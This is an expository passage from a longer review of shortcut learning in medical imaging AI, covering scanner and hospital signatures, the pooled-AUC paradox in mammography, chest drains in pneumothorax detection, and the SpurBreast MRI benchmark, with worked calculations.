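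The generator removed 95.2% of triangles and 91.7% of circles from the test images, but those rates depend on a second network that checked whether a marker was still visible. That network had an AUC of 0.91 on images of 192 by 192 pixels, well below the original detector's 0.993. Rasal and colleagues found that stronger settings removed more markers but altered the brightness and apparent density of the breast, which could itself change a cancer score.

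Their model treats triangles and the cancer label as independent, although the EMBED counts show a strong association. Keeping the label fixed should help, but a triangle can also mark a benign lump. If benign lumps are more common under triangles than elsewhere, the generator might remove part of the lump together with the marker. A researcher would therefore need to run the control edits described earlier and check that the tissue had not changed.

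Rasal and colleagues do not report cancer scores before and after the edits. They nevertheless say that Schueppert and colleagues observed classifiers linking both triangles and circles with breast cancer through shortcut learning. That goes beyond the original evidence, especially for circles, which had no positive association with the label and no effect on AUC.

### Images with only a view marker

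View markers can predict cancer even though they have no connection with the breast. Tsue and colleagues removed everything except the view markers from their images and trained a network to predict cancer from the markers alone. Its AUC was 0.691 on American exams (95% confidence interval 0.644–0.736) and 0.542 on British exams (0.514–0.572).

Tsue and colleagues attribute the American result to images that had no marker. In the American training data, 2.6% of images without a marker had a cancer label, compared with 1.2% of images with one, so a missing marker was a sign of higher risk. They do not explain why the markers were missing. Diagnostic exams, which contain more cancers, may have had a marker written into the image less often. Differences between scanners could also be responsible. Counting markers by exam type and scanner would help to identify the cause.

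The absence of a marker does not seem to account for the whole result. In the American test data, 43% of cancer images and 24% of non-cancer images had no marker, which gives an AUC of

0.5 + (0.43 − 0.24)/2 ≈ 0.59.

The network may have done better by combining several images from one exam, or by using the text on the markers. Text on the American markers names the view, and some views are more common in diagnostic exams. The counts cover screening and diagnostic exams, so the calculation is only a rough guide if the reported AUC is for screening alone.

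In the British training data, 17.7% of images without a marker and 20.4% of those with one had a cancer label. In the test data, the figures were 19.2% without a marker and 18.3% with one. A network could gain little from the marker when the difference was so small and unstable, and the British AUC was only just above chance.

Tsue and colleagues had erased everything outside the breast, so the full cancer model could not use view markers, but this step would not remove a triangle or circle that overlaps the breast.

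Combining the two countries' images makes a missing marker much more informative about the cancer label. In the pooled training data, 7.6% of images without a marker had a cancer label, compared with 1.3% of those with one, a nearly sixfold difference not found in either country's data alone. A missing marker was partly a clue to the country where the image was taken, since about a third of the unmarked images were British, compared with fewer than 1% of the marked ones. Cancer labels were also more common in British images (18%) than in American images (1.5%).

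## Scanner, exam type and source hospital

An image can still show where it came from after every view marker is erased. Two hospitals' images of the same breast could differ in sharpness, contrast and noise across the whole image, without any visible object causing the difference. If cancer is also more common in one hospital's training images than in the other's, a network can use these differences as a shortcut.

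### How equipment alters the whole image

The detector determines the pixel size and some of the noise. Hologic and Siemens detectors use amorphous selenium, with pixels 0.07 mm wide, while GE detectors use a caesium iodide phosphor, with pixels 0.1 mm wide (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*). A lower X-ray dose increases the noise. The grid that absorbs scattered X-rays and the paddle that compresses the breast also affect the image.

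Software on the scanner then reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast for the human eye. Each manufacturer has its own methods, and hospitals can often choose between settings. AI developers mostly work with these processed images because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones.

Mammography equipment varies a lot even within one country. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, collected the settings of 498 UK systems. They found seven scanner models, each with two to seven software versions. Siemens systems used from 80% to 150% of the standard dose. One centre had Siemens processing settings that appeared nowhere else in the audit, so a network could in principle recognise that centre from a single image. The audit did not test whether any of these settings changed an AI score.

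A network can use equipment differences to recognise where a mammogram came from, but the source predicts cancer only if cancer is more common in some sources than in others. Most women in a screening programme have no cancer, while a research collection may include extra cancers on purpose and a referral hospital examines many women with suspicious findings. The women may also differ in age and breast density, which gives the network further clues to the source.

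### American and British exams in one model

Tsue and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2023, using exams from Washington University in St. Louis and the British OPTIMAM database. OPTIMAM is enriched with cancers, so 31.4% of the British exams in their test set contained cancer, compared with 0.9% of the American screening exams.

They trained three versions of the same model. The first used all the exams, the second drew cancers and non-cancers equally from the two sources, and the third did the same but left out diagnostic exams. The table gives each version's AUC.

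| Test exams | All exams | Sources balanced | Balanced, screening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, both countries | 0.945 | 0.920 | 0.905 |
| Screening, US | 0.838 | 0.861 | 0.882 |
| Screening, UK | 0.892 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| Diagnostic, US | 0.855 | 0.862 | 0.809 |
| Diagnostic, UK | 0.745 | 0.764 | 0.743 |

The first model had a higher AUC on the pooled screening exams from both countries than on either country's exams alone. The researchers call this the AUC paradox. Anyone who saw only the pooled AUC of 0.945 would overestimate how well the model detected cancer in each country.

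Networks trained to predict attributes directly from the images had an AUC of 0.954 for the source, 0.798 for the exam type (screening or diagnostic) and 0.978 for the scanner model, so the breast area alone contains information about all three.

Whiterabbit AI, which develops mammography software, funded the study. The training and test images came from the same two sources, so the results do not show how well the remedies would work at a third hospital.

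### Why pooling can raise AUC

AUC compares random pairs of one cancer and one non-cancer, and in a pooled test set the two can come from different sites. Let cᵢ be the share of all cancers that come from site i, and nⱼ the share of all non-cancers that come from site j. A random pair then has its cancer from i and its non-cancer from j with probability cᵢnⱼ, so

pooled AUC = Σ cᵢ nⱼ AUCᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over every combination of sites and AUCᵢⱼ is the probability that a cancer from i outscores a non-cancer from j. The sites' own AUCs supply only the terms in which i and j are the same.

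Suppose site A has 10 cancers and 990 non-cancers, and site B has 500 of each. Scores are normally distributed as in the earlier examples, with an AUC of 0.80 at each site, but every score at B is one standard deviation higher than it would be at A.

| Cancer from | Non-cancer from | Pairs | Share of pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 9,900 | 1.3% | 0.80 |
| B | B | 250,000 | 32.9% | 0.80 |
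| B | A | 495,000 | 65.1% | 0.94 |
| A | B | 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.55 |

The weighted average is 0.89. Almost two thirds of the pairs compare a cancer from B with a non-cancer from A, and B's higher scores make those pairs easy to rank correctly. If B instead had 10 cancers and 990 non-cancers, like A, all four kinds of pair would be equally common and the pooled AUC would be 0.77, lower than at either site.

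The shift also means that a threshold with a 10% false positive rate at A would have a 39% false positive rate at B.

Tsue and colleagues' screening test set had 102 cancers and 11,491 non-cancers from the US, and 590 cancers and 1,290 non-cancers from the UK. About 77% of the cancer/non-cancer pairs therefore compare a UK cancer with a US non-cancer.

The researchers report that the first model's AUC was 0.367 higher for those pairs than for American cancers paired with British non-cancers. Combined with the three screening AUCs in the table, this gap implies AUCs of about 0.98 for the first kind of pair and 0.61 for the second. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, British non-cancers scored about one standard deviation higher than American ones, much as in the invented example.

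### Balancing the sources

Sampling cancers and non-cancers equally from both sources gives each source the same cancer rate during training, so recognising the source no longer helps the model predict the label. The second model's AUC rose in both countries but fell on the pooled set. The gap shrank from 0.367 to 0.092. By the same calculation, a gap of 0.092 corresponds to a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations.

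This is better evidence that the network relied on the source than its ability to recognise the source. When the researchers changed how often each source supplied a cancer but kept the network and test images the same, most of the extra score for British exams disappeared. Equal sampling also changed how often the network saw each population and scanner, so removing the link between source and label may not explain the whole improvement.

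A logistic regression could still identify the source from the models' features, with an AUC of 0.872 for the first model, 0.692 for the second and 0.726 for the third. The third model's pooled AUC now lay between those of the two countries, so a network can evidently keep some information about the source without showing the AUC paradox.

### Leaving out diagnostic exams

Exam type caused a similar problem within the American data. In the test set, 10.2% of diagnostic exams had cancer, over ten times the rate in screening exams. The second model had an AUC of 0.861 on screening exams, 0.862 on diagnostic exams and 0.903 on both together. About 61% of the cancer and non-cancer pairs used to calculate the combined AUC consist of a diagnostic exam with cancer and a screening exam without it.

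The third model was trained without diagnostic exams, which removed 3,848 of the 9,122 training cancers (42%). Its AUC on screening exams was still higher in the US (0.882, up from 0.861) and practically unchanged in the UK. The US test set has only 102 screening cancers, and the two confidence intervals mostly overlap, so the true gain may be smaller.

The third model did worse on diagnostic exams, where AUC fell from 0.862 to 0.809 in the US and from 0.764 to 0.743 in the UK. This matters little for a tool sold only for screening, but a hospital that also used it at assessment would lose accuracy there.

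The simplest explanation for the lower AUC is the loss of training examples. Recognising that an exam is diagnostic cannot help a model rank exams when all of them are diagnostic.

Clips are a second possible explanation for the drop. Most images taken after a cancer diagnosis were probably diagnostic, so leaving out diagnostic exams would also have removed most of the new clips from training. If the second model had used clips to recognise proven cancers, part of the drop would come from losing that shortcut. Reporting AUC separately for diagnostic exams with and without clips would help distinguish the two explanations.

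### Older and newer Hologic scanners

The third model still gave higher scores to images from the Selenia Dimensions than to those from the older Hologic Selenia. Cancer was more common on the newer scanner in both countries' test sets (1.2% against 0.3% in the US, and 64.4% against 29.8% in the UK). Tsue and colleagues do not explain why.

The difference in scores did not produce an AUC paradox. In the US, AUC was 0.925 on the older scanner, 0.860 on the newer one and 0.882 on the two combined. But the model was better at ranking cancers from the newer scanner above non-cancers from the older one than at ranking cancers from the older scanner above non-cancers from the newer one. The gap was 0.083 in the US and 0.102 in the UK.

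These gaps are less certain than the one between countries, because only 14 of the American test cancers came from the older scanner. The researchers did not try balancing the scanners because the American data had too few exams from the older scanner.

### Outside cancer cases in Newfoundland

Developers who are short of cancers can add cases from public collections. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested whether this helps. They started with 5,997 exams from the screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador, 149 of which had findings suspicious enough for recall. (The paper gives this share as 1.29%, but 149 of 5,997 is 2.5%.)

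The expanded training set included abnormal cases from two collections of mammograms from women who had had biopsies. CMMD contains digital mammograms from China, and CBIS-DDSM contains digitised film. All the normal exams still came from Newfoundland.

| Abnormal training cases | AUC on Newfoundland test images | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | 0.686–0.785 |
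| Plus CMMD | 0.644 | 0.582–0.703 |
| Plus CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 | 0.576–0.695 |
| Plus both | 0.620 | 0.550–0.684 |

At a fixed threshold, sensitivity fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%, with little change in specificity.

The researchers then used the same network to identify which of the three collections an image came from. It reached an average AUC of 0.9998, even though they had cropped every image to the breast, blanked the background and rescaled the brightness to the same range. They conclude that the added cases pushed the cancer classifier towards detecting the source of an image instead of disease.

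The near-perfect AUC is evidence that the encoder's features contain information about the source, but it does not show that the abnormality predictions rely on that information. The researchers froze the encoder, a copy of Mammo-CLIP, and trained two separate final layers on its features, one to predict abnormality and one to predict the source. The source layer can use information that the abnormality layer does not use.

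The fall in AUC does not establish reliance on the source either, because all the test images in the table came from Newfoundland. If a model raised or lowered its scores by a fixed amount for that source, all the scores would shift equally and AUC would not change.

The decline may also have other causes. Digitised film looks different from a digital mammogram. The Newfoundland label reflects a decision to recall the woman, while the outside cases have biopsy results. Many of the outside lesions are also easier to see.

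The outside cases may also have displaced local ones during training. Each training batch contained 20 abnormal images. If the researchers drew these evenly from all the abnormal training images, only about three would have come from Newfoundland once CMMD was added, so the classifier would have trained much less on findings like those in the test set.

One result in the paper is evidence against heavy reliance on the source. The researchers also tested the models on mixed sets that included outside abnormal cases, while all the normal exams still came from Newfoundland. Every outside image in these sets was therefore abnormal. If a fifth of CMMD went into the test set, as the description of the data split implies, a classifier that simply recognised outside images would have had an AUC of about 0.95, but the reported AUC was 0.653.

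The small number of suspicious exams also adds uncertainty, since a fifth of the 149 is about 30. The confidence intervals treat the four images from each exam as independent, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes their p-values too low.

A more informative experiment would add both normal and abnormal exams from each outside source, in the same proportions as in Newfoundland. Neither CMMD nor CBIS-DDSM contains normal exams, so the researchers would need another collection. They could also repeat the experiment with other foundation models (large networks trained in advance for reuse). *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (2025) and *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026) are about how such models transfer between mammography datasets.

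### Software updates and new scanners

Scores can also shift after a hospital has installed an AI tool. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran an AI tool on three years of exams from a UK regional screening programme. After a software upgrade on the mammography equipment, the share of women the tool would have recalled roughly tripled. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version. With those thresholds, the tool would have recalled 277 of 303 cancers detected at screening (91.4%).

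Mackenzie and colleagues identify the upgrade as version 1.10.0.412 of the Hologic software and put the increase at about fourfold. They write that the change in sharpness was hardly visible to the human eye. The release notes list a higher dose for breasts up to 50 mm thick, along with optional changes to the skin edge and to the display of implants.

Google's mammography tool also had different recall rates on different scanners. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that it would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. They describe this as a doubling in their discussion, though the ratio is 1.7. The women imaged on the two scanners may also have differed.

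The researchers then ran the tool at 12 London screening sites without using its results in anyone's care. They had set its thresholds using exams from around 2016, but the trial began in late 2023. In the first weeks the tool would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers adjusted the thresholds after about two weeks, and the tool's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The problem did not show up in the AUC for individual breasts, which was 0.98 in both the older data and the trial. New scanners were only one possible cause, because the radiologists' behaviour and the mix of cases had also changed.

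In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) compared three scanners within one Swiss screening programme. They ran ProFound AI, a commercial tool from iCAD, on 22,673 exams.

| | Siemens Inspiration | GE Pristina | Philips MicroDose L50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged at a shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
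| Best threshold for the device | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at the device's own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at the device's own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

A lower cancer rate does not explain the low Philips scores, since radiologists detected 5.7 cancers per 1,000 exams on that scanner, slightly more than on the other two. The scores were still about 10 points lower on average after adjustment for age, breast density and several other characteristics.

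Separate thresholds raised sensitivity on the Philips scanner from 65.7% to 77.1%, still the lowest of the three. With only 35 cancers on that scanner, the confidence interval runs from 59.9% to 89.6%. The researchers also chose and tested the thresholds on the same exams, which tends to overstate performance on new exams.

The same threshold can give different sensitivities on two scanners even when AUC is nearly identical. In *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system for breast cancer*, the tool had an AUC of 0.93 on one vendor's exams and 0.92 on another's. A threshold of 10 gave a sensitivity of 90.1% on the first and 81.8% on the second.

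Some studies found little variation between scanners or sites. Kundu and colleagues found no significant differences between scanners in EMBED except for lower sensitivity on the GE Pristina, which had few images. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated replacing one of two readers with AI on 275,900 mammograms. The results were at least non-inferior to ordinary double reading for every vendor and site. However, the simulation measured the whole reading process, in which a human reader and arbitration can correct some of the AI's errors, so the AI's own scores could still vary between scanners.

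### Score changes without a shortcut

An unfamiliar scanner, like an unfamiliar object, can change a model's scores even if the model never learned to associate it with cancer. An iCAD executive told Blum and colleagues that the company had trained its tool mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic scanners, which would make the Philips scanner unfamiliar.

Hickman and colleagues found that networks can perform much worse on images from unfamiliar equipment. They trained each network to recognise dense breasts using images from a single manufacturer, so the manufacturer could not predict the label during training. The network trained on Hologic images had an AUC of 0.98 on Hologic, 0.90 on Siemens and 0.56 on GE images. The network trained on GE images had an AUC of 0.97 on GE images and below 0.70 on images from each of the other manufacturers.

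Chance differences between training sets are unlikely to explain this, because five more networks trained on separate sets of Hologic images had AUCs between 0.974 and 0.982 on the Hologic test set. The study does not separate the effects of the detector from those of image processing, and its results for density may not apply to cancer.

Some scanner effects also apply to radiologists, because a poorer image can hide a cancer from any reader, regardless of what the software has learned. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven aspects of how an image was made, including the machine version, dose and compression force. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*, such differences affected both radiologists and AI.

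The most direct test, similar to erasing a clip, would change only the scanner's signature in an image and measure how the score changes. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) comes close to this by generating versions of EMBED images that look as if they came from another scanner. The edited images correctly predicted whether AUC would rise or fall on real images from that scanner in 96% of the combinations of model and scanner. But they underestimated the size of the change, so a small effect in such a test does not rule out a larger one in practice.

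### Scanner and site effects on clip studies

Pooling data from different hospitals can make clips predict cancer even if they do not at any one hospital. Suppose that, in the earlier example, clips appear in 5% of all images at site A and 30% at site B, equally often with and without cancer. The likelihood ratio of a clip is then 1 at each site. In the pooled data, clips appear in 29.5% of cancers and 13.4% of non-cancers, a ratio of 2.2. Developers should therefore count clips separately for each source. Balancing the sources, as Tsue and colleagues did, would return the ratio in this example to 1.

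Scanner differences could also distort a comparison of scores between women with and without clips. In the unadjusted Johns Hopkins comparison, the false positive rate was 2.3 times as high in the clip group as in the reference group. Suppose a software update tripled false positives, in line with the rise in recalls that de Vries and colleagues found. The update could explain the whole difference only if every woman with a clip had her exam on the new version and no more than about 15% of the reference group did. That split is unlikely in a study of routine exams from one institution over seven months, but a smaller imbalance could explain part of the difference.

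Software updates can also change how the clip itself looks. The release notes that Mackenzie and colleagues collected list an improved metal artefact algorithm in version 1.9.0 of the Hologic software. The notes do not include its effect on objects as small as a clip. Researchers who erase or insert clips to test a model should therefore record each image's software version and report results separately for each version.

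## Device and hospital artefacts in other medical images

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air is trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows clearly on an X-ray. Like a clip in a cancer awaiting surgery, the drain is in the image because someone has already found the disease. Researchers have tested many more models for reliance on drains than on clips.

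The drain is linked to the label because it treats the condition. In other images, the link arises because a clinician suspected disease, because of how the hospital organises its work, or because data were pooled. The cause of the link determines where it will fail.

### Chest drains and collapsed lung

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it had missed had no drain. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain. AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one, and positive predictive value was 0.90 and 0.60 respectively. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid the poor result for patients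 without a drain, who most needed the diagnosis because patients with a drain were already being treated.

The paper does not specify the controls for each AUC. If both had the same controls, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two AUCs, 0.91, so the controls probably differed. The choice of controls can greatly change the AUC of a model that relies on drains.

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, varied the controls deliberately. They collected 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital and recorded which images showed a drain. Drains appeared in 507 of 677 images with a pneumothorax on one side (74.9%) and in 293 of 2,302 controls (12.7%). The likelihood ratio is 5.9, almost the same as for clips in the invented training set earlier. A detector that recognised only the drain would have an AUC of

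0.5 + (0.749 − 0.127)/2 ≈ 0.81.

The established algorithms in the comparison, which had learned from public images without outlines of the disease, did no better than 0.778.

The researchers also tested two newer prototypes. Algorithm 1 was trained on public images, with outlines of the collapsed lung for 47% of the positive images. Algorithm 2's training data had outlines for every positive image and also included images from other hospitals. The table gives AUC for one-sided pneumothorax against all the controls.

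| Pneumothorax images | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| With a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |

If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, these figures imply that images with a drain score on average 0.67 standard deviations higher than those without one for Algorithm 1, and 0.39 higher for Algorithm 2. The outlines may have caused the improvement, but the added hospitals could also have contributed.

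The size of the pneumothorax does not explain the gap. The lung had separated from the chest wall by less than 1 cm in about 40% of images in each group, and by more than 2 cm in 28% of images with a drain and 32% of those without.

Rueckel and colleagues then tested the hardest case for a model that relies on drains, comparing pneumothorax images without drains to controls with them. Algorithm 1 could not tell the two groups apart. In the opposite comparison, where every pneumothorax image had a drain and no control did, its AUC rose as high as 0.856. The two comparisons correspond to the bias-conflicting and bias-aligned subsets described earlier. No published study has compared such subsets for biopsy clips.

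A drain also appears to raise the score when there is no pneumothorax. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found consistently higher scores in images with drains, for men and women and for images with and without the disease. Some controls with drains may still have had a little trapped air, which Rueckel and colleagues warn can be invisible on an X-ray, so their high scores were not necessarily all false alarms.

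### Newer models and two exceptions

Training on larger collections has not removed the problem. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested several large pretrained networks on small pneumothoraces by training a simple classifier on their features. Most did well when the image contained a drain, but none did better than random guessing without one.

A network need not rely on drains, however. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, built a system that first finds the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. They report comparable performance with and without drains. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded images with drains and still reported AUCs above 0.94, so a network can detect the disease from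 the lung itself. This result does not show how the system would respond to a drain.

These findings are convincing because they come from different networks and hospitals. But most come from comparing different patients, and a drain often accompanies other changes, such as those left by surgery, which may also affect the score. Erasing the drain from an image and scoring it again would separate the drain's effect from theirs.

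### Looking for drains inside MedCLIP

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, studied MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports (the name is unrelated to biopsy clips). They froze the part of the model that processes images, attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, at successive depths, and trained each probe to predict pneumothorax from the features at its depth.

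The last probe had an AUC of 0.840 on NIH images with drains and 0.812 on those without. The gap of 0.028 is far smaller than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains. If drains raised the score of every image containing one by the same amount, neither AUC would change.

The drain labels are also a problem. In the test set, 63% of the pneumothorax images and 46% of the others were labelled as having a drain, which gives a likelihood ratio for pneumothorax of only 1.4. Another network had supplied the labels for images without a pneumothorax. When the researchers checked five images, they found a drain in three that the network had labelled as having none. The 46% also looks high compared with the 12.7% in Munich, where the patients were lying down and many were critically ill, so the network may also have labelled drains that weren't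 there.

Pedersen and colleagues also measured confidence, defined as how far a prediction is from 0.5. From the 13th of the network's 16 blocks onwards, confidence was clearly higher for images with pneumothorax than for those without, and among those without, it was higher when a drain was present. They take this as a sign of a shortcut. However, a prediction can move away from 0.5 in either direction, so the higher confidence for images with a drain but no pneumothorax could mean that the probe's scores were further towards "no pneumothorax". Plotting the scores would show which direction they moved.

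The late rise agrees with earlier experiments in which researchers added artificial shortcuts to training images. Noise spread over the whole image affected the early layers, while a small red square affected the later ones. A biopsy clip is also a small object in one place, so a similar search in a mammography model would need to include the later layers.

Pedersen and colleagues could not distinguish these patterns for scanners in a Spanish collection. The test set had only 82 pneumothorax images, four of which came from one of the two scanner makes. Images from that make also carried an "R" marker that a network could detect as a local object.

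### Marks left by a suspicious clinician

A surgeon may draw on the skin around a mole before removing it, and a clinician may photograph a lesion beside a ruler to record its size. If they do so more often for lesions that prove malignant, a network can use the ink or the ruler to predict cancer. When Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) submitted *SpurBreast*, a breast MRI dataset, to a conference, a reviewer pointed them to a dermatology study of the correlation between surgical skin markings and malignancy.

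Researchers can test the effect of ink unusually cleanly by photographing a mole, drawing beside it, photographing it again and comparing the model's two scores. The lesion stays the same, and the ink is real rather than digitally added. They cannot do the same for biopsy clips, because the radiologist places the clip after removing tissue with a needle. Mammograms from before and after the procedure therefore differ by the missing tissue and any haematoma as well as by the clip.

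*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examined a general-purpose model prompted to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the concepts the model used most was "wiring", which matched images with pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. The paper calls this an obvious shortcut, because such equipment suggests that a doctor thought the patient was ill. That explanation fits monitor leads better than pacemakers, which treat a heart problem that may have no other sign on the X-ray.

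Whether a device is a shortcut also depends on the label. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a network on X-rays of bones and joints labelled "normal" or "abnormal", and its AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.91 overall. Hardware counts as abnormal in that dataset, so recognising the metal is part of the task. Recognising a biopsy clip would likewise be part of the task if the label included benign findings, but it would be a shortcut if the label were biopsy-proven cancer.

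### Hospitals combined in one dataset

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

Because the rates differed so much between the two hospitals, sorting the NIH and Mount Sinai test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. Tsue and colleagues described the same paradox in mammography five years later.

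The network's AUC in Indiana was 0.815, below the expected 0.931, but networks trained on one hospital's data did no better there, with AUCs of 0.725 (NIH) and 0.756 (Mount Sinai). Pooling the data had inflated the expected performance without clearly making the network worse elsewhere. Only 39 of the Indiana images were positive for pneumonia, so a moderate difference in either direction could have gone undetected.

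A second experiment gives better evidence that the network relied on the hospital. The researchers drew five samples, each with 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every sample, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the hospitals varied. The last two columns give the trained network's AUC. The column for the hospital alone is calculated from the pneumonia rates.

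| Pneumonia, NIH | Pneumonia, Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Pooled test images | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The pooled AUC rose whichever hospital had more pneumonia, as expected if the network was using the hospital as a clue. The AUC in Indiana was lower after training on each unequal sample than after training on the balanced one, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the harm at a new hospital is less certain than the gain on the pooled images.

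A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It made particular use of a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have prevented this, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

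Pooling can make the link nearly perfect if all the positive images come from one source and all the negatives from another. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers who had few X-rays of the new disease often added older collections as controls. The US National Academies include *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) in a list of shortcut studies, and the paper's title states its conclusion. The Newfoundland mammography study had a similar design, in which only the abnormal cases included outside images.

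A lower AUC on new data is not enough to show that a classifier relies on a shortcut. *Impact of retraining and data partitions* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 between two sets of X-rays from a single institution. The second set extended almost a year later than the first. Patients, treatment and the virus could have changed in that time, and any of those changes could lower the AUC even if the classifier used no shortcut.

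### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research collection, to predict whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer. A knee X-ray should not reveal either habit, but the networks reached AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

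The networks probably combined several indirect clues. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. A companion paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), identifies the clinical centre as a potential shortcut for predicting patients' outcomes. Eating and drinking habits could also differ between centres.

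The centre probably does not explain the whole result for beer. If a network could recognise only which of two groups of centres an image came from, it would reach an AUC of 0.73 only if the share of patients from one group differed by 46 percentage points between abstainers and drinkers. The knee itself may contain other clues. According to ZME Science, the networks could also predict a patient's sex, which affects the size of the bones and can be related to drinking. Sex would be a confounder visible in the anatomy rather than an artefact of the scanner.

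Mammography developers could train a network to predict something that cannot be inferred from breast tissue, such as the weekday of the exam. An AUC well above 0.5 would suggest that clinic schedules or equipment leave traces in the images, though a cancer model might not use them.

### Portable scanners and hospital departments

Zech and colleagues also found that pneumonia rates differed between departments within Mount Sinai. Staff use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department. Among patients with portable X-rays, 41.1% of those on the wards and 32.8% of those in the emergency department had pneumonia. A network identified which of the two departments an image came from correctly for all 6,254 test images.

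The researchers found the reason only when they looked at the images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed, and they carried distinctive text that labelled the side of the body and identified the scanner as portable.

Recognising the department, even perfectly, would barely have helped predict pneumonia. About 94% of the portable X-rays with pneumonia and 92% of those without it came from the wards, so predicting pneumonia from the department alone gives an AUC of only 0.51.

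Portable scanning could be more informative in a collection that also included healthier patients X-rayed in the radiology department. Hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for sicker patients, so a model that relied on this pattern might perform well at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model would still have limited clinical use, because a doctor already knows that the patient is too ill to leave the ward. Testing at outside hospitals can therefore miss a shortcut created by common medical practice, even though it can expose one created by pooling data from different hospitals.

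### A breast MRI dataset with built-in shortcuts

SpurBreast provides a more controlled test. Won and colleagues divided scans of more than 900 patients with invasive breast cancer into slices with and without a tumour. In each experiment, they tied one feature completely to the label in the training and validation sets. In the ethnicity experiment, for example, every slice with a tumour came from a white patient and every slice without one came from an Asian patient. The test set did not have this link.

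The table gives accuracy for two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B. The baseline in the first row was trained on a random sample of 400 patients.

| Feature tied to the label | ResNet-50, validation | ResNet-50, test | ViT-B, validation | ViT-B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Scanner's magnetic field strength | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Image upside down | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
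| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Menopausal status | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
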